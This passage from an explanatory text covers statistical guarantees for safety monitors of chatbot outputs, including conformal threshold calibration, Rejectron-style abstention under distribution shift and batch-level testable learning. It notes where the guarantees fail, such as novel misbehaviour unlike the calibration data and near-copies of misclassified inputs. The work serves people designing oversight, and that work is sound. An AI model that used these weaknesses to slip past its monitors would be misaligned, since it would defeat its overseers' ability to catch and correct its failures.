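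*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives the same theorem for the split and full versions, and notes that the full version often yields more precise results because it doesn't set any data aside. But it takes more computation. A split method needs one fitted model, while a full method for classification or prediction has to fit one for every possible label of every new output, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. This could be practical for a Mahalanobis detector but hardly for a guard model. Full calibration also means the monitor is no longer frozen, since the fit changes with each output. The method is transductive only in that sense, because one new output's p-value still doesn't depend on the other new outputs.

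### One threshold for a whole conversation

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate a monitor that checks an answer repeatedly as the chatbot writes it. At each step, an external model estimates the probability that the output so far is safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. Their false-alarm rate is the share of safe sequences that trigger an alarm at any step, so a sequence checked ten times counts only once.

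They choose the highest threshold for which

(n / (n + 1)) × false-alarm rate on the calibration data + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 99 safe sequences and a limit of 5%, the threshold may trigger alarms on at most four of them, because (4 + 1)/100 = 5%. As before, this controls the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets. A second version uses a confidence bound, so the limit holds for all but a chosen small share of calibration sets. It needs a threshold that triggers fewer alarms, and usually more data.

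The tests covered step-by-step mathematics, single exchanges with harmful content (FineHarm), and conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave (Anthropic's Red Teaming data). Both versions kept false alarms within the guaranteed limits on all three. They were competitive with a more complex method that fits a separate statistical model for every step, and they caught failures earlier. In mathematics, they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through on average, although the complex method caught more of them.

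Recall depended on the external model. On FineHarm, where that model had been trained on the same dataset, the monitors caught nearly all the harmful outputs. On the Red Teaming data, where the external model was Llama Guard, a general guard model, they caught less than 80%, even with generous limits on false alarms. In another test, Schirmer and colleagues replaced the external model with the chatbot's own token probabilities, which required no extra computation. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, recall on mathematics fell from over 90% to around 50%. The calibration worked equally well in both cases, because a weak signal lowers recall without affecting the guarantee.

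The same method can instead limit missed failures. The operator calibrates on unsafe sequences and picks the lowest threshold that misses few enough of them. Schirmer and colleagues found that this kept misses within the limit, but it raised many false alarms when the limit was strict. The guarantee now requires new unsafe outputs to be exchangeable with those in the calibration set. Outputs that show a new kind of misbehaviour are, almost by definition, not exchangeable with them, so the recall guarantee does not hold in the case where an operator would most want it.

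### Abstaining where the rules disagree

The two-worlds argument assumes that the monitor must give a verdict on every output. If it may abstain, and perhaps pass the output to a person, a guarantee becomes possible even when old and new data have nothing in common. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved this for an algorithm called Rejectron, which takes labelled training outputs and an unlabelled batch of new ones:

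1. Train an ordinary rule h on the labelled outputs.
2. Search the class for another rule that agrees with h on all the training outputs but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new batch, not counting outputs already set aside.
3. If there is such a rule, abstain wherever the two disagree and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, use h to label the remaining outputs.

Each round sets aside more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. If the true rule belongs to the class, few errors remain when the algorithm stops. The true rule agrees with h on the training data, because both label those outputs correctly. If h were still wrong about more than a share ε of the batch, the true rule would qualify in step 2, and the algorithm could not have stopped. Rejectron thus searches for other rules that fit the training data and abstains where they disagree with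 h.

Rejectron needs the whole batch to decide whether to accept an output. Suppose each output is a number, the unsafe outputs fill a single unknown interval, and the training data contain ten safe outputs at the whole numbers from 1 to 10. If one new output lies at 4.5, calling it safe risks one error. If 40 new outputs lie between 4 and 5, the unsafe interval might contain all of them, so calling them safe risks 40 errors. Rejectron can therefore accept an output that arrives alone and abstain on the same output when it arrives with many others like it.

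With n labelled outputs and n unlabelled ones, the theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The share of future outputs from the new source that the monitor gets wrong is at most 2ε\*, and it abstains on at most a share ε\* of outputs from the old source, where

ε\* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

and d is the VC dimension of the class. It is 1 for a cut-off on a single score and 4,001 for a linear probe on 4,000 activations. The table gives ε\* for δ = 5%.

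| Labelled outputs, with as many unlabelled | Cut-off on one score | Linear probe on 4,000 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.4% | Over 100% |
| 1 million | 1.1% | 68% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | 7.8% |

For a realistic probe, the formula therefore guarantees nothing until the operator has many millions of labelled outputs. Real performance may be far better than this bound, but the general dependence on d and n can't improve much. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes, no method can reduce errors plus abstentions below a constant times √(d/n), so halving the total takes about four times as much data.

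The theorem requires that the relation between outputs and labels stay the same, that the class contain a rule that labels every output correctly, and that the old and new outputs both be random samples. A second theorem doesn't require the new outputs to be a random sample, so it covers any batch of them, but it limits errors only on that batch. Neither theorem applies when even the best rule in the class makes mistakes. If that rule is wrong on 2% of both old and new outputs, no method can guarantee that it will err on less than 5% of new outputs and abstain on less than 5% of old ones.

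The price in abstentions depends on how much has changed:

abstentions on new outputs ≤ abstentions on old outputs + total variation distance

If 30% of new outputs are of a kind not in the old data and the rest are unchanged, the monitor may abstain on that whole 30%, plus up to ε\*. If the old data and new outputs don't overlap at all, it may abstain on everything. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method where uneven abstentions would do harm, and recommend collecting more varied training data in such cases. An example might be a monitor that sent every conversation in one language to human reviewers.

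The experiments used handwritten letters and a simpler method, which trains one classifier to distinguish training examples from test examples and abstains on examples that are clearly from the test set. The training data were lower-case letters. When half the test letters were capitals, the method could make few errors while rejecting few lower-case letters. An existing method that used only the training data to learn when to abstain also did well, with an error rate of 0.8%. But when half the test set consisted of near-copies of letters that a classifier had got wrong, the existing method's error rate was 77%, because each copy looked normal on its own.

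### Rejecting a whole batch

Step 2 of Rejectron assumes the operator can find the best rule in a class for any labelled dataset, which is often too slow to do exactly. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), the computational difficulty of this kind of learning lies, in general, between that of ordinary learning when the class contains a perfect rule and when it doesn't. A newer method in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) avoids the search by fitting a polynomial to the labelled data, then using unlabelled examples from both sources to decide where to abstain.

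*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) makes the computation easier by accepting or rejecting the unlabelled batch as a whole instead of deciding on each output separately. If the algorithm accepts the batch, it returns a classifier with a certificate of low error on the new source. It must accept if the new inputs follow the same distribution as the old ones. The paper gives efficient algorithms for halfspaces (the rules that linear probes use), intersections of halfspaces and decision trees. These algorithms require training inputs that either follow a bell curve in every direction or consist of evenly distributed values of +1 and −1, and real activations are unlikely to do either exactly.

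*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this kind of rejection as much coarser than Rejectron's. If 5% of a day's conversations came from a new kind of agent, a monitor using Rejectron might abstain on little more than those, but a test of the whole batch could reject the batch and leave the operator with no certified verdicts on the other 95%.
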